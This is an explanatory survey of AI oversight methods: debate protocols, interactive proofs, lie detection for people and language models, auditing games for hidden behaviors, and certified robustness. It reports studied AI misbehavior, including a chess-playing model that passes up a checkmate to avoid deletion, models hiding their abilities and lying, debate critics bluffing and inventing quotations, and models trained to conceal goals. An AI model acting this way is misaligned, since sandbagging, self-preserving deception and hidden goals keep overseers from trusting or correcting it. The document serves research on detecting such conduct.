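Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the judge misses the lie in this round only if it picks the number where the lines cross. The chance of that is at most 1 in 101. The prover has to send the expression before learning the number, so it can't tailor the expression to that number.

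Checking the four values directly would have been quicker, but with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ values, or about 10³⁰, and the judge needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g at the end. In practice, the arithmetic keeps only remainders, so the numbers stay small. The range of random numbers is a security parameter, because adding one digit to it makes the prover about ten times less likely to get away with a lie. Unlike RSA, the protocol does not rest on an unproved assumption, and it works against a prover with unlimited computing power.

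Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, used this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a judge can check in polynomial time by questioning one untrusted prover. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, as well as problems such as deciding who will win a game of Hex on a board of any size. A judge with little time can therefore check answers that might take exponentially long to find.

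The method needs a formula that has a value at x = 5, which human judgment does not provide. A person can judge a contract clause fair (1) or unfair (0), but that judgment has no value at 5. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that theorists treat human judgment as an oracle, a box that answers questions but has hidden workings. Shamir's theorem does not extend to calculations that consult an oracle, and other researchers have proved that no efficient protocol with a single prover can handle all such calculations.

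Some of these calculations are easier to check. Suppose the verdict on a long contract would stay the same even if 1 percent of the human judgments changed. Chen and colleagues show that the judge can then rely on spot checks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the number of human judgments needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by that fraction, so it is on the order of 100 however long the contract is. Asking several people each question can make a verdict less sensitive to individual mistakes. But spot checks don't help if one hidden clause can ruin the contract, and a dishonest drafter would choose that kind of flaw.

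### Adding an opponent

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover to handle human judgment. In their paper *AI safety via debate*, two equally capable AI systems take opposing sides, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. They proved that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way if both sides play perfectly. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result still holds when the computation can use an oracle.

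The second debater's job is to show the judge a mistake in the first debater's argument. Suppose the first debater presents a calculation with a million steps, one of which is wrong. The second debater says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function and cites the documentation of a library the function uses. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version. A person can now settle the argument by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

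Debate rewards honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the 2018 paper stated as an assumption. Chen and colleagues add that both systems need real incentives to argue and similar abilities. The proof for perfect play avoids these problems by assuming that both sides have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the wrong half.

### Flaws that neither side can find

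Barnes and Christiano tested the rules of debate by having people debate each other, and reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). They fixed several problems, such as debaters changing a word's meaning partway through. But they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In their summary, reproduced in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, they wrote that they "don't have a fix" for this problem.

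They call such an argument obfuscated. Neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find its flaw, even if the opponent knows that the conclusion is false. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes, as in RSA encryption. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to pick it out reliably at every stage, the opponent would have to factor the number.

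A judge in this case could run the quick test. The problem is more serious when the opponent disbelieves the conclusion for a reason the judge can't check, such as long experience with similar cases. If the judge rejected every argument that the opponent called obfuscated, a dishonest opponent could defeat any long argument by making that complaint. If the judge instead accepted every argument without a known flaw, the judge would accept the dishonest arguments too.

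### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to have the debaters write out the complete argument instead of breaking it down piece by piece. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent checks the steps and shows the judge one that is wrong. The honest side does not need much more computing than it would take to solve the problem. The number of human judgments stays fixed as the problem grows, so a person might read only a few sentences of a contract, however long it is. The researchers used Lean to check one of their main theorems, which allows for inconsistent human answers.

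Their method requires a complete argument short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why one may not exist. An AI system might reach its answer in a few steps that it can follow, while a version that people could follow would be too long for it to write. In the software example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

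### Betting on where the flaw is

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, the prover still breaks a claim into smaller ones, but the other debater, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then chooses one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. At the last stage, a human judge gives the answer. The prover earns points by correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

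In the example of the 617-digit number, suppose the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges. The estimator can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing the factor, and give almost no chance to the claim that all ten are empty. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it cannot reliably find a wrong estimate, and the estimator wins without locating the flaw.

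This makes it harder for an honest prover to win, because an estimator can cast doubt on many true claims at once. The proof that an honest prover can win assumes that the prover can correctly answer every smaller question its argument raises. It also assumes that the argument is stable, which limits how much doubt about the conclusion can build up from small doubts about the parts. An argument has stability ρ if making each part wrong with probability ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

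Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so a 1 percent doubt about each study causes at most a 4 percent doubt about the conclusion, and the conclusion's stability, ρ, is 4. If an argument depends on all ten of its steps, a 1 percent doubt about each step can cause a 10 percent doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

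An honest prover's guaranteed score is also lower when its argument is less stable. The theorem guarantees an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, and training might not pick up such a small reward. The estimator's work also grows about eightfold with each smaller claim added to a level. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence better than it suits mathematical proofs, which one wrong step can invalidate.

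If the assumptions fail, the protocol rejects some true claims, but the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

Training may not produce such good estimators. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to play both roles in debates about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave nearly all of them about an even chance.

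Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. Their results don't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak to break down a claim sensibly. They also used short debates and did not test obfuscated arguments. Their experiment shows that the theorem does not guarantee successful training, but it gives little evidence about how well much stronger models would do.

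### Missing information or missing skill

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from experiments in which the judge could not see the relevant facts. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design. Two debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, then argue for different answers to a question about it. A program verifies that their quotations are genuine. For comparison, other judges take part in what researchers call consultancy, where they hear from a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for.

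Judges generally did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when people acted as advisers, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that the other side left out. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI debaters could help weaker judges in this way, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

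The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered alone. This suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters giving the judge information it lacked. The comparison with consultancy had also made debate look better, because for many questions an adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is worse than no adviser.

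*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it disagreed with. An AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In debate, a second copy of the model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognized both right and wrong solutions.

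| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by proposer alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
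| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. A good critic might give an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection as an opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pair.

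Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that debate can make up for some of a judge's missing skill. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, and debate still made it a much better judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a mathematics task in a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and concluded that the judge has to be above some threshold of ability for debate to help.

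### People as judges

Debate may help people even when they can't check the answer themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They selected human judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again.

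Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 percent (38 of 92 people) to 57.6 percent (53 of 92). With a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the final result was not impressive, since 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. The difference between the final scores for debate and for a single adviser could also be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, gave the best result, 65.3 percent.

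AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent when the researchers gave it no beliefs in advance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts after a debate. A copy that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a copy that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. This result counts against the idea that lies are harder to defend. But the researchers had instructed some of the copies to hold false beliefs, which may have made those copies less likely to change their answers, and the pattern reversed in panels that mixed different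 models.

Together, the experiments suggest that debate can more easily make up for a judge's missing information than for missing skill, provided the judge can trust the evidence. A certified quotation settles what a story says. The people judging claims about supersonic aircraft also lacked information, but they had only two confident accounts and no certified source. Missing skill is harder because the critic has to turn its better understanding into something the judge can check. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving an input that makes it fail, but there may be no evidence as short and decisive for a flaw in a research plan.

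### Training the debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, so its effect on a model after many rounds of training matters more than whether a single debate helps a judge. Early attempts to train models as debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported that such training made judges more accurate on questions about stories.

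The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a more demanding test because it measured whether the model's own answers improved. They added a critic to the setup in which their model had learned to impersonate the judge, and trained the same model as both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25.

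| Training method | Highest share of correct answers on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the true answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell. This stability is the more useful result, because developers who don't know the true answers could not tell when to stop training.

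However, the critic did not become honest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but gave it points only when the judge rejected the solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time because the judge was biased toward long answers. The researchers had to limit critiques to at most 150 words, which also limits how well an honest critic can explain a subtle error. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

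With a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply restored the model's accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that replies add nothing, perhaps because their critics had not been trained in a way that rewarded bluffing.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic to label solutions right or wrong, using the true answers, and it learned to do so accurately. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The test used mathematics problems, where the judge could check individual steps, so persuading a judge of the truth may be harder still in fields with no agreed way to check.

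### When the gap widens

Debate would give the defender a lasting advantage only if it kept working as AI systems became more capable than their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this with four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points.

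They considered a chain of supervision in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. From their fitted curves, they estimated how often such a chain would succeed when the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
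| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed nearly half the time. Success rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. The figures depend on the rules of each game and on how the researchers defined a win, so they are not estimates of how often real oversight would fail. In the sum-check protocol, a judge can choose random numbers from a larger range to cancel out any advantage the prover has. Nobody has found an equally easy way for a human judge to cancel out a debater's advantage.

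## Questioning a liar: whether deception is harder to sustain than to expose

Debate relies on an opponent to point out lies, but a questioner without one can still try to catch a liar by asking more questions. A truthful witness only has to report what happened, because true answers cannot contradict each other or any genuine evidence. A liar has to invent answers that fit together and fit any evidence the questioner may be holding back. If each question takes the questioner little effort but makes the lie harder to maintain, the number of questions is a security parameter.

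One way to measure the liar's burden is to count the pairs of answers that could conflict. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten answers give 45 and twenty give 190. This count overstates the difficulty, because a liar who keeps to one coherent story avoids most conflicts without checking each pair.

Lying is harder for two people who have to answer separately. Suppose two people claim to have had lunch together, and a questioner asks about details they didn't prepare, each with four equally plausible answers. If they are lying and guess independently, they will agree on any one detail a quarter of the time. If they did have lunch together, suppose they agree 90 percent of the time, since memory is imperfect.

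| Questions | Pairs of answers from one witness | Chance that two liars agree on everything | Chance that two truthful witnesses agree on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1% | 59% |
| 10 | 45 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 20 | 190 | 1 in a trillion | 12% |

Truthful witnesses will probably disagree about something, so the questioner should count disagreements instead of treating one as proof of a lie. Over twenty questions, the truthful pair would give conflicting answers to two on average, and the liars to fifteen. The difference is easy to see, provided the questioner can find details the liars have not agreed on in advance.

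### Two provers who cannot confer

Separating witnesses helps even against liars with unlimited computing power. Shamir's theorem shows that a judge who questions one prover can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that a judge who questions two provers separately can do the same for any problem in NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE and which theorists believe is much larger. Theorists write this result as MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for interactive proofs with multiple provers. In a NEXP problem, every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in exponential time, so the evidence may be far too long for the judge to read.

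A map puzzle shows why it matters to question provers separately. Suppose two provers falsely claim that a certain map can be colored with three colors so that no neighboring regions match. The judge asks each prover, separately, for the color of one region. Half the time the judge asks both about the same region, and their answers must match; the rest of the time the judge asks about two neighboring regions, and their answers must differ. A single prover who heard both questions could make up suitable colors every time.

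Provers in separate rooms can't tell which test they are taking, so each in effect has to answer from a complete coloring of the map. If their colorings differ anywhere, the first test can expose them. If the colorings are identical, some border must have the same color on both sides, and the second test can reveal it. On a map with 20 regions and 45 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 90 chance of exposing the lie, so the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 70,000.

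In a NEXP problem, the equivalent of the map can have exponentially many regions, so the judge would almost never check the one bad border. In the theorem's proof, the provers therefore have to encode their answer so that a single flaw shows up in many places.

The theorem allows the provers to agree on a strategy beforehand, so it also covers two copies of the same AI model. A developer can easily stop the copies from communicating. But the method works only on claims with an exact mathematical definition, and nobody has such a definition for "this model has no hidden goal".

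### Spotting lies without help

People are only slightly better than chance at telling whether a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest.

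These figures are weak evidence about skilled questioning, because Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had training or special aids, or already knew the speaker. The judges in the remaining studies had to rely on a brief encounter and had no evidence to check the answers against.

How well people seem to detect lies also depends on the measure. The same 54 percent accuracy corresponds to a standardized difference of about 0.4, which Bond and DePaulo describe as slightly above average for a finding in social psychology. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* argues that researchers should compare rival methods on a common measure. Otherwise, a method that produces a significant difference in honesty ratings can seem better than one that is right 54 percent of the time, even if it detects no more lies.

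### Evidence the suspect does not know about

Suppose the police have a video of a suspect entering a shop where a theft took place. If they ask an open question about the suspect's afternoon, an innocent person will probably mention the shop. A guilty one who doesn't know about the video may deny having been there. *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that guilty suspects typically contradict evidence in this way, and that showing them the evidence at the start lets them construct a story around it. Researchers call the alternative the strategic use of evidence. According to Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers' veracity judgments*, the suspect first describes events without interruption, and the interviewer then asks specific questions while holding the evidence back.

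In one experiment, 82 police trainees interviewed 82 mock suspects, some lying and some telling the truth. Trainees taught to use evidence strategically judged 85.4 percent of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1 percent for the others, which matches 35 and 23 correct judgments out of 41. With so few interviews, the true rate for trained interviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 93 percent, but even 72 percent is far above 54 percent.

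Hidden evidence gives the questioner the same kind of advantage as a secret key, because a suspect can know exactly how the technique works and still not know which answers are safe. But unlike a defender, who can lengthen a key, the questioner cannot create more evidence at will, and each piece loses its value once the suspect has seen it.

### Questions nobody has rehearsed

A questioner with no evidence can compare two suspects' answers. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, separately interviewed pairs of people about a restaurant lunch that they had either had together or invented. The interviewers began with typical questions, which liars would expect. They then asked about the layout of the restaurant and the order of events, and had each person draw a plan of the room. The liars' answers matched less well than the truth tellers', but only on the unexpected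 questions. By comparing those answers, the researchers correctly classified up to 80 percent of people, with the drawings working best. That figure comes from the best of several measures, so it may overstate how well an interviewer would do with a new group.

Unexpected questions have helped less when observers had only one person's answers to judge. Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket*, found that children's willingness to answer such questions was a clue to whether they were lying. But adults who watched children answer unexpected questions were no better at spotting lies than adults who watched them answer expected ones.

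Lies about plans may be even harder to catch. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus on a computer and others to install presentation software. An interviewer stopped them beforehand and asked about their plans. Neither human raters nor software found any difference in how plausible or detailed the two groups' answers were.

Another technique makes lying more tiring, for example by asking people to tell their story backwards. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* found that this did not help observers detect lies about what people intended to do, and in one experiment the observers did worse than chance. It cites two earlier studies of intentions with accuracy between 70 and 77 percent, but one used only two observers.

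These results fit the consistency argument fairly well. Questioning worked best when the questioner could compare an answer with something outside the liar's control, such as a video or another witness. A planned event has not happened yet, so there may be no such evidence, and a truthful person has no memory of it. This is discouraging for questioning an AI model about a hidden goal, which resembles a plan more than a past event.

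### A witness that can be reset

An AI model is in some ways easier to question than a person, because a developer can copy and rerun it. The developer can return the model to an earlier point in a conversation, which removes its memory of later questions and prevents it from adjusting its answers to fit them.

Making lying more mentally demanding may not work on a language model, however, because it does about the same amount of computing for each word, true or false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers an extreme case, a model that is only a huge table of stored responses. An observer might call some of the responses deceptive, but the model would look them up in the same way as the honest ones. Real models are more complicated. The paper states with fair confidence that to carry out a complicated plan, current models need to write out long reasoning,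 which a developer can read.

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a fixed set of yes-or-no questions after it had given a true or false answer. The questions had nothing to do with that answer. Some were factual, such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?", and some were nonsense. The researchers reset the conversation after each question so that none could affect the next. They then applied a simple formula to the pattern of replies to estimate how likely the original answer was to be a lie. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when they asked it directly, "Did you just lie?"

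The lie detector's AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. This one scored above 0.99 on factual topics it had not seen before and 0.76 in role-plays, such as one where a pet seller hid a breed's health problems. When models gave in to a user's mistaken opinion, the original version scored 0.42, worse than guessing, although an improved version reached 0.74.

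The method has not held up well. It averaged only 0.567 across newer models in a July 2026 lie-detection contest, according to EleutherAI, an AI research group that took part. One likely reason is that the detector's score in 2023 closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, so it may have been detecting models that were in the middle of lying about everything. A model that lies about only one subject would answer unrelated questions normally.

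Resetting also lets developers catch a model contradicting itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models a question neutrally, then started over and asked it under pressure. In one scenario, a model playing chess learned that its operators would delete it if its rating got too high. It passed up a checkmate in two moves, then repeated its weaker choice when asked to reconsider. In scenarios where models hid their abilities, every model tested lied more than 76 percent of the time.

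A human suspect would remember the first interview and could try to repeat the same answer. The model under pressure has no record of its earlier answers, so exposing the contradiction takes almost no effort. But the developer has to know which pressure to remove. If training has given the model a reason to lie, every copy has that reason, and there may be no neutral answer for comparison.

Some models can also recognize lies when shown the transcript. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 at judging its own answers. Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, and smaller models did little better than chance. All of them did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether "you" had. Most versions of the test included the instructions that had pressured the model, so a model that reads well could often identify a lie without special knowledge of its own motives.

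Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma models to detect lies. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it covered, but only to 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. The detectors seem to have learned the features of particular scenarios, which would not help a developer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect.

### Falsehoods that may not be lies

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector cannot catch a model that believes what it says. Hopkins and colleagues suggest three ways in which a false answer might not be a lie:

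- **The model may not know why it answered as it did.** They placed a star next to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, after examples in which the star marked the right one. Models chose the starred answer and then justified it by the content of the question. The part of the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about the star's effect.
- **The answer may be a reflex.** A model that is unsure of a fact may agree with the user because of how the question is worded, without any plan to mislead.
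- **The situation may change what the model believes.** A model playing a company's spokesperson may take on the spokesperson's beliefs along with the role.

These possibilities make experiments hard to score. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, review their list of candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

The problem also affects model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead have changed its belief or learned a phrase by rote. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven groups of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

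The researchers built 13 new models that reason openly about a secret but deny it in their answers. One believes that its user is female and denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. As with the restaurant drawings, an indirect question revealed what a direct one did not. The trained belief about gender affected these models' behavior on 60 to 78 percent of new prompts, according to the team's online summary, also titled *Did you lie?*. The test worked partly because the researchers already knew the secret. An investigator who didn't would have no particular reason to ask for a French translation.

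Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on the 13 models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | Internal numbers | 0.52 |
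| "Did you lie?" probe | Internal numbers after that question | 0.65 |
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |

The first three had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. Only the reasoning judge did well on lies the models had been trained to tell, and it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose secrets were visible in their reasoning.

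The results on instructed lies were more encouraging, since all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models. But the failure on trained lies matters more for alignment, because developers mainly worry about goals that a model acquires in training.

Tests on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and dishonest answers, had already given reason for similar caution. The lies in the collection vary widely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one setting in which a model denies knowing something after the user reveals a harmful purpose, and another in which a model claims the opposite of how it usually describes itself. Cooney and colleagues report that unrelated questions and probes both scored near chance in many of the collection's settings.

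Models can also confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and concealment, and on 17 to 27 percent of them it confessed to things nobody had trained it to do. A developer who treated every confession as true would waste time on the false ones.

### Searching for a hidden behavior

An auditor often has to discover what, if anything, a model is hiding, without a particular statement to check. Researchers practice this with auditing games, in which one group trains a secret behavior into a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its trainers scored it. In another game that year, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the models that were hiding their abilities.

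Both results appear in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that the game could be repeated many times. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or inventing citations on AI safety, and also trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

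| Method available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting internal numbers to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In the middle three rows, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without that help, the three methods did no better than chat, because the agent rarely used them well.

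The three successful methods go beyond ordinary questioning, but they do not involve reading the model's internals. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, which ordinary chat rarely uncovered. The agent had such a model write the user's side of a conversation, a technique with no equivalent in human interviews, and the model kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

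Tools that read or changed the models' internals were less useful overall. On models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent if the model had learned its behavior from written descriptions of it, but made no real difference if it had learned from examples. On models given the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than without them. Changing a model's internal numbers to make it more honest often led it to admit to faults it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

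The models that were hardest to audit had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession. Audits of them succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on average, and none of the tools helped by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows whether future models with hidden goals will be more like the easy cases or the hard ones. The main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, the model that often confessed falsely, so they may not apply to models with more self-knowledge.

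*How to train your model organism* (2026) found another reason audits vary, using models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors who relied only on a model's text were much more successful when its written reasoning openly mentioned the bias. Questioning may therefore work less well on models that hide more.

Developers can also investigate a model by training it further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this exposed the hidden behavior in all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers started with 13, but six did not show their supposed behavior clearly enough to be a fair test, because an audit that found nothing in them might be correct.

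### When an honest answer and a lie look the same

If two models deny having a goal in the same words, and only one of them has it, the denials alone can't reveal which one is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) created this situation and tried to tell the models apart with a probe, a small program that classifies a model's internal numbers. They removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials and 3 percent of the true ones.

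This is a large improvement on the probes in Cooney and colleagues' experiment, and Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their detector works well in that setting too. They trained it on 163,016 examples covering 28 kinds of source, most of them with falsehoods that anyone could identify from the conversation. The detector also uses several layers of the network at once, while simpler probes use only one. Its success suggests that the earlier failures were partly due to weak detectors, and that lies about hidden goals have something in common with more obvious falsehoods.

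If 10 of every 1,000 denials were lies, even this detector would flag about 30 honest denials along with about nine of the lies. A developer could investigate the 39 flagged denials, but would need other evidence to show that any one of them was a lie.

EleutherAI's results in the July contest suggest that a model's internals matter less when someone can check the facts. Its best detector that didn't use internals had a small trusted model answer each question on its own, then compare that answer with the suspect's. This scored 0.926 AUROC, and adding information from the suspect's internals raised it only to 0.945. EleutherAI acknowledges that the method depends on the trusted model answering correctly, so it may fail when a stronger model reports a new discovery. It also would not have helped with the two identical denials, because a trusted model has no independent information about another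 model's goals.

The probe's high score comes from models whose goals the researchers had chosen. *AuditBench* warns that this kind of narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of a model's internals, which may make the resulting goal easier to detect than one that developed gradually. Cooney and colleagues point out that to test a lie detector, researchers must first show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore measure success only on lies they can expose in another way. A model might also behave differently if it suspects a test, which Cooney and colleagues list as another obstacle to using lie detection in a safety argument.

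## Proofs about trained neural networks

A lie detector can only estimate whether a model is hiding something. A proof like seL4's covers every input, but it shows that the code does only what a written specification allows. Nobody writes such a specification for a neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs look right. Researchers have still proved some facts about trained networks, mostly certified bounds, which are limits on how a network can behave over a whole set of inputs.

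### What a robustness certificate covers

Most certified bounds concern image classifiers. An attacker can usually alter a photo so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network gives it another label. Developers have trained networks to resist such attacks, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount that stronger attacks later broke many of these defenses. A certificate ends the contest for a defined set of images by proving that

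F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

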